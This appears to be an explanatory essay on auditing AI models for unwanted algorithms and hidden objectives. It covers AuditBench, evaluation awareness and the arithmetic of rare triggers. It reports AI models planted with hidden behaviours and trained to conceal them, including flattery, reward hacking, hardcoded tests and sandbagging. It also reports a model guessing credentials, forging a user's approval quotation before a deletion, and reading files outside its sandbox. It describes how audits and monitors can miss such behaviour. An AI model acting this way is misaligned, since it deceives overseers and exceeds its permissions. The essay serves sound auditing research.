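Even in theory, the speed-up applies to other problems only if translating them into 3-SAT doesn't add too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of problems whose solution must be a connected part of a graph. The natural translation needs on the order of n log n variables, which is enough to cancel the speed-up.

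### When the right algorithm is missing

Even an unlimited search can't find an algorithm outside the hypothesis space. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), every circuit found in a real large language model by then had required researchers to describe the full algorithm in advance. Decompilation has since relaxed this requirement for small transformers.

If an auditor tolerates some mismatches, a wrong candidate can stay within a generous limit, so the version space may never become empty and the auditor would miss that warning. It helps to decide beforehand how often to expect the right candidate to fail.

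Suppose the auditor expects the right algorithm to match 98% of the network's outputs and runs 200 random tests. The right algorithm should fail about four of them. If even the best candidate fails 15, the right algorithm is almost certainly not on the list of candidates, because it would fail at least that many in fewer than one in 50,000 audits. This holds however long the list is, since the best candidate can't fail more tests than the right algorithm if both are on the list. It assumes that the failures are independent and that the 98% estimate is sound.

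The tests must be random because, as with the XOR formulas, experiments chosen to separate the listed candidates can hide the problem. Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, a paper on automated experiments, quote a warning that "experiment design is only ever as good as the underlying model". If all the models are wrong, experiments chosen using them may test cases that don't matter. The paper cites studies in which random experiments did better than chosen ones for this reason.

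The list may also describe the wrong kind of component. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of neurons, circuits or larger populations as a hypothesis too. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still read information about a task from a population of neurons after excluding the neurons that individually responded to the task. An auditor who has explained a behaviour with a few neurons can try the same check. If the remaining neurons also carry the information, and the behaviour continues without the original few, the hypothesis space should include explanations that involve a whole population.

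### Approximate fits and shared components

In a large network, even the right algorithm may match poorly because small errors accumulate. A candidate might describe 12 successive steps, each correctly on 98% of inputs. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the answer, the candidate will match the network's output only about 78% of the time, and a 90% threshold would eliminate it. An auditor who sees good matches at each step but a poor match at the end should suspect accumulated errors before rejecting the algorithm.

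Another sign is that a harmless change to the test changes the list of survivors. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that one discovery method returns markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts, and that common measures of a circuit's accuracy depend on how researchers set up the evaluation. If a candidate survives with one wording and fails with another, the auditor can't tell whether the failure rules out the algorithm or only reflects the wording. It would be safer to repeat the test with several wordings and report which candidates survive all of them. The paper aims to certify that a circuit stays the same when the dataset changes by a limited amount.

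Shared components cause a different problem. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* describes a common assumption that each basic part of a circuit performs a single operation. Under that assumption, ten components that might each perform any of three operations allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. If each component can perform one, two or all three operations, it has seven options, and the number of combinations rises to 7¹⁰, or about 282 million.

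An auditor can look for shared components by measuring performance on tasks that the candidate algorithm doesn't cover. If changing a component supposedly used for addition also affects the model's grammar, the component may also contribute to grammar, or the change may have disrupted later layers. Replacing the component's value with one from another ordinary input usually disrupts later layers less than setting it to zero. But no set of addition tests can rule out a role that matters only on other tasks, so the auditor should report which tasks they checked.

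### Testing where an ensemble disagrees

An auditor who can't store the whole version space can still use a small collection of candidates to choose useful experiments. In *query by committee*, a method from 1992, the learner keeps several models that fit the data and tests the input on which they disagree most. SampleSy applied much the same idea to programs, but it could draw its sample from a stored version space and check the whole space before stopping.

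A smaller committee is more likely to miss unusual predictions. Suppose the members are random draws from the version space, and 10% of the surviving candidates predict something unusual on a certain input. A committee of two has an 81% chance of including none of them. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 44 members, or about 4,600 if only one surviving candidate in a thousand makes the unusual prediction.

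ATLAS uses a related method to work out how an unknown agent learns from rewards. The agent repeatedly chooses between two options, like a gambler with two slot machines, and each choice either pays or doesn't. An experiment is a schedule that sets in advance which options will pay on each trial. After two random experiments, the system repeats four steps:

1. Train 128 small recurrent networks to predict the agent's choices, with different penalties for complexity.
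2. Select a few that predict well on data held out from training. The published examples use two.
3. Search for the schedule on which the selected networks disagree most.
4. Run that experiment on the agent and add the result to the data.

To measure disagreement, the system simulates behaviour from each network and calculates ℓᵢⱼ, the average log-probability that network j assigns to behaviour simulated from network i. The score is the average of ℓᵢᵢ − ℓᵢⱼ over all pairs of different networks. For a single choice, two networks that assign probabilities of 90% and 10% to "left" score 1.76, while two that assign 60% and 40% score 0.08.

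The search goes through the schedule entry by entry and keeps each change that raises the score. When Éltető and colleagues used it to separate a slow learner from a faster one, it produced a schedule in which first one option gave rewards, then both, then only the other. The schedule moved to a new phase once the two learners began to behave alike. One reward was also unexpectedly missing, and the learners reacted differently to its absence.

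The researchers tested the full system on two simulated agents with known algorithms, Q-learning and leaky actor-critic. They judged the data it collected by training new networks on it and checking whether the best network had the same variables and dependencies as the agent's algorithm. After 100 experiments, the best network did in all eight runs for both agents. Random selection needed 1,000 experiments to do as well. Schedules of a type designed by experts also needed 1,000 for Q-learning and never reached that level for the actor-critic agent.

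An auditor could treat a neural network as the unknown agent. But Éltető and colleagues knew that their recurrent networks could represent both algorithms, and an auditor usually can't be sure of this. The method also uses only behaviour, so it can't distinguish behaviourally equivalent algorithms except by preferring simple ones. Even with tiny agents, each cycle took 30 to 60 minutes because the system trained its networks from scratch.

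The main disadvantage compared with a full version space is that the members of an ensemble can all agree on a wrong prediction, even if the true algorithm is in the hypothesis space. They may share a bias, because all 128 networks learn from the same data and the penalties favour simple explanations. If the agent behaves oddly only after ten losses in a row, and no experiment has yet produced ten losses in a row, the networks will probably all predict ordinary behaviour. Their agreement then gives no reason to test that case.

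A more varied ensemble may help. Éltető and colleagues found no significant overall difference between three ways of selecting the networks, but choosing uniformly from all of them had an advantage over the standard method after 50 experiments. When ordinary recurrent networks, which are harder to interpret, chose the experiments, the resulting data were almost as useful for finding the right structure. An auditor could therefore combine several types of network to choose experiments, even if only one type gives readable explanations.

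### Agents that propose and test mechanisms

Another substitute is to have language models propose the candidates. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this and also runs the experiments. One agent proposes a hypothesis, using a database of 13,000 studies of how AI models work. A second turns it into an experiment, choosing from 32 methods of analysis and intervention. A third checks the results and tests whether supported conclusions hold for other methods, datasets or models. If they don't, a fourth decides whether to revise the hypothesis or the experiment.

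Mechanist reproduced experiments from 16 papers more reliably than Claude Code, a general coding agent, and AI-Scientist, an earlier research system. In one case study, it also found a behaviour that few auditors would have listed. It trained a model to give unsafe laboratory advice, kept only the model's safe answers, and trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy then gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of laboratory questions that included images, up from 20.3% before this training. When the safe answers came from a normal model instead, the rate was 18.3%, so the increase was not an effect of training on safe laboratory answers in general.

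Another case study looked at how models handle false beliefs. Suppose a prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is actually in New Jersey. The model should answer "New Jersey" when asked where the final is and "Los Angeles" when asked what James believes. In Pythia-1B, Mechanist found one attention head that mattered for questions about James's belief and three that mattered for questions about the fact:

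| Heads set to zero | Accuracy on the person's belief | Accuracy on the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The one "belief" head | falls from 0.86 to 0.34 | stays at 0.71 |
| The three "fact" heads | rises to 1.00 | falls from 0.78 to 0.21 |

The second row fits at least two explanations. The three heads might supply the fact, or they might stop the model from repeating the place mentioned in the prompt. Either way, removing them would make the model answer "Los Angeles" too often. An auditor could test which explanation is right by removing the heads and asking where the final is without mentioning James. The model should make more mistakes under the first explanation and change little under the second. Mechanist calls the heads "correction" heads, which is closer to the second explanation, but these accuracy figures alone don't establish it.

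A system like this can add candidates that no person has thought of, but it doesn't keep every candidate that fits. Its workflow ends once a conclusion appears reliable and robust, even if a rival could pass the same checks. An auditor also can't tell whether a missing rival failed a test or was never proposed. The agents may share blind spots, because Claude Opus 4.7 powered all four in the case studies. A different model, GPT-5.4, reviews the work only if the third agent is not satisfied, so a mistake that the first three agents all miss never reaches it.

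Hu and colleagues argue that interpretability needs explicit rules for moving from results to claims about mechanisms, and some of their rules would help here. Before an intervention, researchers should state what operation they think a component performs, which later quantities should change and which should stay the same. They should also check whether the model uses a piece of information, because information that can be read from the activations may not affect the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites similar recent calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims.

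Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience of how such predictions rule out rivals. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, both halves of its brain show preparatory activity. Each half might maintain this activity alone, the two might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. The first result alone could mean that each half restores itself, but the second counts against that. Together, the results suggest that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

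Mechanist could apply the same approach by requiring every proposal to come with at least one rival and an experiment for which they predict different results, and by recording which explanations each result eliminated. The record would still include only the rivals that the agents thought of.

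## Auditing for an unwanted objective

An auditor can apply the same method when the hypotheses are objectives, meaning accounts of what a model's behaviour aims at, such as giving honest feedback. An objective is a useful hypothesis because it predicts what the model will do in untested situations. But a good objective and a bad one can predict the same behaviour in every case the auditor has checked.

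Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained language models to have hidden behaviours, so that they could measure how well auditors find them. Some of these models give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behave normally with everyone else. Suppose an auditor has three candidate objectives for such a model and asks it to comment on drafts:

| Who asks | Draft | "Be honest with everyone" | "Please Anthropic's researchers" | "Please all AI researchers" |
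|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student | weak | criticism | criticism | criticism |
| A student | strong | praise | praise | praise |
| An Anthropic researcher | strong | praise | praise | praise |
| An Anthropic researcher | weak | criticism | praise | praise |
| A researcher at another AI company | weak | criticism | criticism | praise |

The cases in the first three rows eliminate none of the objectives, however often the auditor repeats them. A weak draft from an Anthropic researcher separates honesty from the other two objectives, and a weak draft from a rival company's researcher separates those two from each other. The minimax branch rule would select one of these two cases first, but only if the auditor had already thought of all three objectives.

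Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a less artificial example. A small fraction of the model's computer-use training tasks began at a login screen, supplied no password, and rewarded guessing. When the user does supply a password, the objectives "use only the access you were given" and "get past the login screen" predict the same behaviour, so the researchers built new tasks with a login screen and no password. Mythos 5.1 tried to guess the credentials every time, as did the other Claude models they tested, and in around 20% of runs it attempted something more drastic.

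That result rules out the hypothesis that the model uses only the access it was given, at least for tasks of this kind. It doesn't show how broad the unwanted objective is. The model may try to get around any obstacle to finishing a task, or it may have learned to get around only login screens. Testing it with a different obstacle, such as a file it has no permission to read, would help distinguish these two possibilities.

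Predicting behaviour from an objective, as the table does, also requires an assumption about the model's beliefs, just as predicting the effect of an intervention from an algorithm requires a mapping. For example, a model can please Anthropic's researchers only if it believes that the user is one. This assumption causes the most trouble when the model may believe that it is being tested.

### The arithmetic of rare triggers

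Suppose a model shows an unwanted behaviour on one input in a million. The chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, and for 100,000 tests that is about e^(−0.1), or 0.90. The same calculation for other numbers of tests, and for a more common behaviour, gives:

| Random tests | Chance of missing a behaviour on one input in 10,000 | Chance of missing a behaviour on one input in a million |
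|---|---|---|
| 4,100 | 0.66 | 0.996 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.37 |
| 3,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.05 |

If an auditor initially thinks there is a 2% chance that the model has such a trigger, 100,000 clean tests lower that to about 1.8%. Yet a model with the trigger that answers 100 million requests a day would show the behaviour about 100 times daily. Match accuracy doesn't help either, because omitting a behaviour this rare barely lowers it.

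The 4,100 in the first row is roughly the number of investigations per model in Anthropic's automated audit. The comparison is loose, because each investigation usually contains many conversations and starts from a scenario that somebody chose. Still, Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are so rare that "no feasible number of investigations could characterize them well", and calls this an inherent limitation of testing behaviour.

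Some of the behaviours it did find were rare. Anthropic monitored internal use of the model and found it working around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model supplied a quotation the user had never written. An external partner also caught the model reading files outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) in one of thousands of trials.

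Random testing is so inefficient here that an auditor has to find inputs on which the behaviour is more common. The flattering feedback might appear in one conversation in a million overall, because few users say that they work for Anthropic, but appear nearly every time such a user submits a weak draft. An auditor can also use a list of candidate objectives to choose which inputs to test, and if the right objective is on the list, a handful of tests could confirm it.

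*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) gives an idea of how many trials a search takes when the auditor knows what to look for. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The paper breaks the incident into four steps and tries to reproduce the misbehaviour in each. One model receives a short description of the behaviour, invents a scenario and simulates the surroundings. A second model carries out the task, and a third judges whether the behaviour appeared. This method reproduced all four behaviours, but some took far more trials than others. An auditor who gave every candidate the same number of trials could therefore find one behaviour and miss another that is also present.

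### Games with planted objectives

In those trials the auditing model started with a description of the behaviour. A real auditor has to come up with that description. Researchers study this harder task by planting an objective in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it.

Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained their model to conceal its objective, which was reward hacking, or pursuing a high score in ways its trainers had not intended. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that the study analysed eight auditing techniques. Marks and colleagues introduced one of these, in which the model writes the *user's* next message. A model that has learned to conceal its objective in its own replies may still reveal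 it when writing as the user.

Three out of four is an encouraging result, but it concerns one model and one objective, and the teams can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as the researchers like. They took Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and gave it one of 14 behaviours. Some are conspicuous, such as flattering every user. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. For each behaviour they made four models, which gives 56 in total, by combining two choices:

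- They planted the behaviour either with example conversations that demonstrate it or with synthetic documents, which are invented texts that describe a model behaving that way.
- They then trained the model not to confess, either by showing it good non-confessing answers or by a stricter method that also penalised the confessions.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten predictions, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

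The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. Black-box tools that let it prompt the model in unusual ways made almost no difference when the agent operated them itself (34.5% to 35.0%). Success rates rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% with the three "scaffolded" versions of these tools, in which another model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results.

White-box tools helped mainly on models trained on synthetic documents, and only with the milder training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models trained on example conversations. On models with the stricter training, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with the tools than without them.

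The training method affected the agent's success rate about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which combined synthetic documents with the milder training, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which combined example conversations with the stricter training. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group a naturally occurring hidden objective would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that it could be harder to find than any of theirs, because such narrow training leaves unusually readable traces in a model.

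### Ten guesses are not a version space

The ten predictions only loosely resemble a version space. The agent reports several candidates instead of one, but it can submit a prediction that its own evidence contradicts and drop a candidate that nothing has excluded. It can also stop without running any test that separates two of its predictions. A successful run may therefore end with one correct prediction, nine wrong ones and no indication of which is correct.

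Thinking of the right candidate is probably a large part of the difficulty. If the agent had the list of 14 behaviours and picked ten at random, without any contact with the model, it would include the right one in 10/14, or 71%, of runs, which is a higher rate than the best tool achieves. The real agent has no such list and must choose from everything that might be wrong with a language model.

The failures that Sheshadri and colleagues describe fit this reading. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that handles only the test cases. A white-box tool found activity in the model related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is a strong hint. The agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding in response, and never thought of hardcoded tests.

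The evidence was even clearer in another case, where the model became drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation went on and the summaries the agent read described exactly that. The agent mistook this for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. An auditor who had written down both candidates could have distinguished them with one long conversation about a neutral subject in which the user makes a few factual mistakes. A sycophantic model should go along with the mistakes from the start, while a model whose only quirk is growing enthusiasm should correct them with increasing enthusiasm.

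Tools can also narrow the list of candidates without the agent noticing. One supplied transcripts from Petri, an automated tester whose standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them spent those questions on ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without it almost never raised. The overall success rate fell to 30.9%, but the losses were uneven:

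| Planted behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with Petri's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholds information that might be used to harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

An auditor could run the agent both ways and pool the predictions. Pooling is the union operation from version space algebra. The pooled list would probably cover more behaviours than either list alone, and the auditor would have up to 20 candidates to test.

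Some tools produce evidence about an altered model instead of the one being audited. One white-box tool pushes the model's activations towards honesty, and the altered model's outputs often described faults that the original didn't have. Agents pursued these false leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3%. An auditor can reasonably draw candidates from such outputs, but the outputs shouldn't count for or against any candidate until the auditor has tested the original model.

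The tools worked best when they supplied a candidate that the agent could check by questioning the model. With chat alone, the agent rarely discovered that the model flattered Anthropic's researchers, and no white-box tool helped. The scaffolded tool that has the model write the user's messages produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different AI companies, the comparison shown in the last two rows of the table of drafts. On the two models with milder training against confession, the agent succeeded in 15 and 14 of 16 runs.

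White-box evidence can serve the same purpose. For a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model. It succeeded in 8 when it also had a tool that translates activations into readable topics. The tool showed activity about regulation and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with another white-box tool and in 15 with two scaffolded black-box tools.

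In AuditBench, the agent mostly used the tools to propose candidates and tested them by chatting. The benchmark doesn't measure what would happen if the agent also had to name a rival for each prediction and run an experiment to distinguish them. That requirement might well have helped with the enthusiastic model. It would have done little for the model that hardcoded its tests, because the agent never had the right candidate. A stronger agent might also do better on both counts, and Anthropic's 2026 models are far more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5.

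### When the model recognises the test

Every calculation so far assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. If it can tell the two apart, the auditor needs to consider at least four candidates:

| Candidate | When it recognises a test | When it takes the situation to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Well behaved throughout | good | good |
| Well behaved only in tests | good | bad |
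| Badly behaved only in tests | bad | good |
| Badly behaved throughout | bad | bad |

When a model behaves well in a test it recognises, the first two candidates remain, and more such tests cannot separate them. Bad behaviour is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it leaves the other two candidates. For example, a model might take a harmful action because it has concluded that nothing around it is real.

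The loss of evidence is easy to calculate. Suppose a model that behaves well only in tests would misbehave with probability m whenever it fails to recognise one, and that it recognises a share r of the auditor's tests. Each clean result then multiplies the odds in favour of "well behaved throughout" by

1 / (1 − m(1 − r)).

If m = 0.5 and the model recognises none of the tests, each clean result doubles the odds, so 20 of them multiply the odds by about a million. If the model recognises 90% of the tests, 20 clean results multiply the odds by only 2.8. If it recognises all of them, clean results don't change the odds.

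An auditor would therefore like to know r, and it is hard to measure. The usual method is to have another model search the written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, explain why the result is only a lower bound. They cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, for two versions of Claude:

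| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The newer model was less likely to remark spontaneously that it was being tested, but far more likely to say so when asked directly. Its answers aren't conclusive either, because the question may prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have during the test.

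White-box methods might detect that a model recognises a test even when it never says so, but researchers can check a method only if they know when the model does recognise one. Donnelly and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognises a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to a well-known multiple-choice exam. It appeared in 2.6% of answers to one set of harmful requests, and in 93.9% when the instructions said the conversation was an evaluation.

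They then tried three families of white-box methods, all built on the original model so that the methods carried no information about what the symbol meant. None reliably predicted from the activations whether the symbol would appear. The researchers consider this an easy case because their model relies on conspicuous cues. The case is also artificial, and the symbol may not track recognition perfectly. Still, an auditor who finds no sign of recognition in the activations shouldn't conclude that there was none.

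Developers report such signs in their own models. Anthropic took activations from an early version of Mythos 5.1, mostly on transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, and used a tool to turn them into short English descriptions. In one simulated conversation, the model supported a lonely user over many months and behaved well. One of the descriptions read "reward-model scoring example", though nobody had mentioned grading. In other transcripts, the descriptions suggested that the model took an unauthorized action because it thought its surroundings were fake. This fits a model that behaves badly only in tests, but it also fits one that behaves badly throughout. Because the transcripts were not a random sample, they don't show how common either pattern is.

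The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's results for a later model, Mythos 5.2. Recognising the test appeared to influence a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because the odds formula needs m as well as r, and m cannot be inferred from the 43% figure.

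Research on other models hasn't settled the size of the effect. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which strengthening or weakening a model's recognition of tests changed its behaviour on safety tests, though the direction of the change varied between models. They also cite a 2026 study of open models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers.

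Those experiments suggest how an auditor could distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only in tests. The auditor can change the model's activations so that it processes a test as if it were ordinary use, then check whether its behaviour changes. In an earlier experiment that Donnelly and colleagues describe, an intervention of this kind reduced a behaviour that researchers had trained a model to show only in tests. But if the auditor uses the wrong mapping, the behaviour will stay the same, and a model that behaves well only in tests will seem to behave well always.

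Monitoring real use avoids this problem because most of those situations aren't tests. Anthropic found the invented quotation this way. But the people monitoring a model can't choose its inputs, so they may wait a long time for a case that separates the remaining candidates.

### What an audit report could state

An auditor who has tracked candidates in this way can report more than a pass or a fail. A report on the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers might contain the following table, in which the results are invented:

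| Candidate | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | excluded | praised 19 of 20 weak drafts from users who said they worked at Anthropic |
| Pleases all AI researchers | excluded | criticised 20 of 20 weak drafts from users at other AI companies |
| Pleases Anthropic's researchers | open | fits both results |
| Pleases anyone who seems to be testing it | open | fits both results if a user from Anthropic looks like a tester and the others don't |
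| Pleases Anthropic's researchers and has an unrelated trigger | open | no sign in 10,000 random conversations, which excludes only rates above about 3 in 10,000 |

A reader can see at once which experiment should come next. Someone could submit a weak draft in a format that looks like an obvious test, without mentioning Anthropic.

The report would need to state the conditions under which the exclusions hold, including how many mismatches the auditor allowed before removing a candidate, whether the evidence was black-box or white-box, which tests were random, and how often the model seemed to recognise them. It should also say where the candidates came from. The table omits any objective that nobody thought of, and no experiment can exclude such an objective, but readers can better judge the risk of an omission if they know, for example, that one AI agent proposed the whole list in an afternoon.

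Developers already publish part of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It tells readers to weigh its results together with the remaining failures, the model's recognition of tests and the limits of monitoring. Anthropic names areas that its automated audit covers thinly, such as tasks with several agents and very long tasks. It also says that outside evaluators, rather than its own tests, caught several recent incidents. An auditor could turn each of these warnings into a row of the table by naming an objective that would appear only in a particular setting, such as a very long task.

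An auditor who finds nothing should also report how often the same procedure succeeds when there is something to find. The auditor can measure this by running the procedure on AuditBench's 56 models, which all have a planted behaviour. On the hardest group, the average success rate was 22.2%. If a procedure with that success rate finds nothing in a new model, a 2% prior probability that the model has an unwanted objective falls only to about 1.6%, even if the procedure never raises a false alarm. AuditBench can't supply the false alarm rate, because it has no models without a planted behaviour and the agent must make ten predictions every time. To estimate that rate, the auditor would have to add models with nothing planted and allow the agent to answer that it found no unwanted objective.
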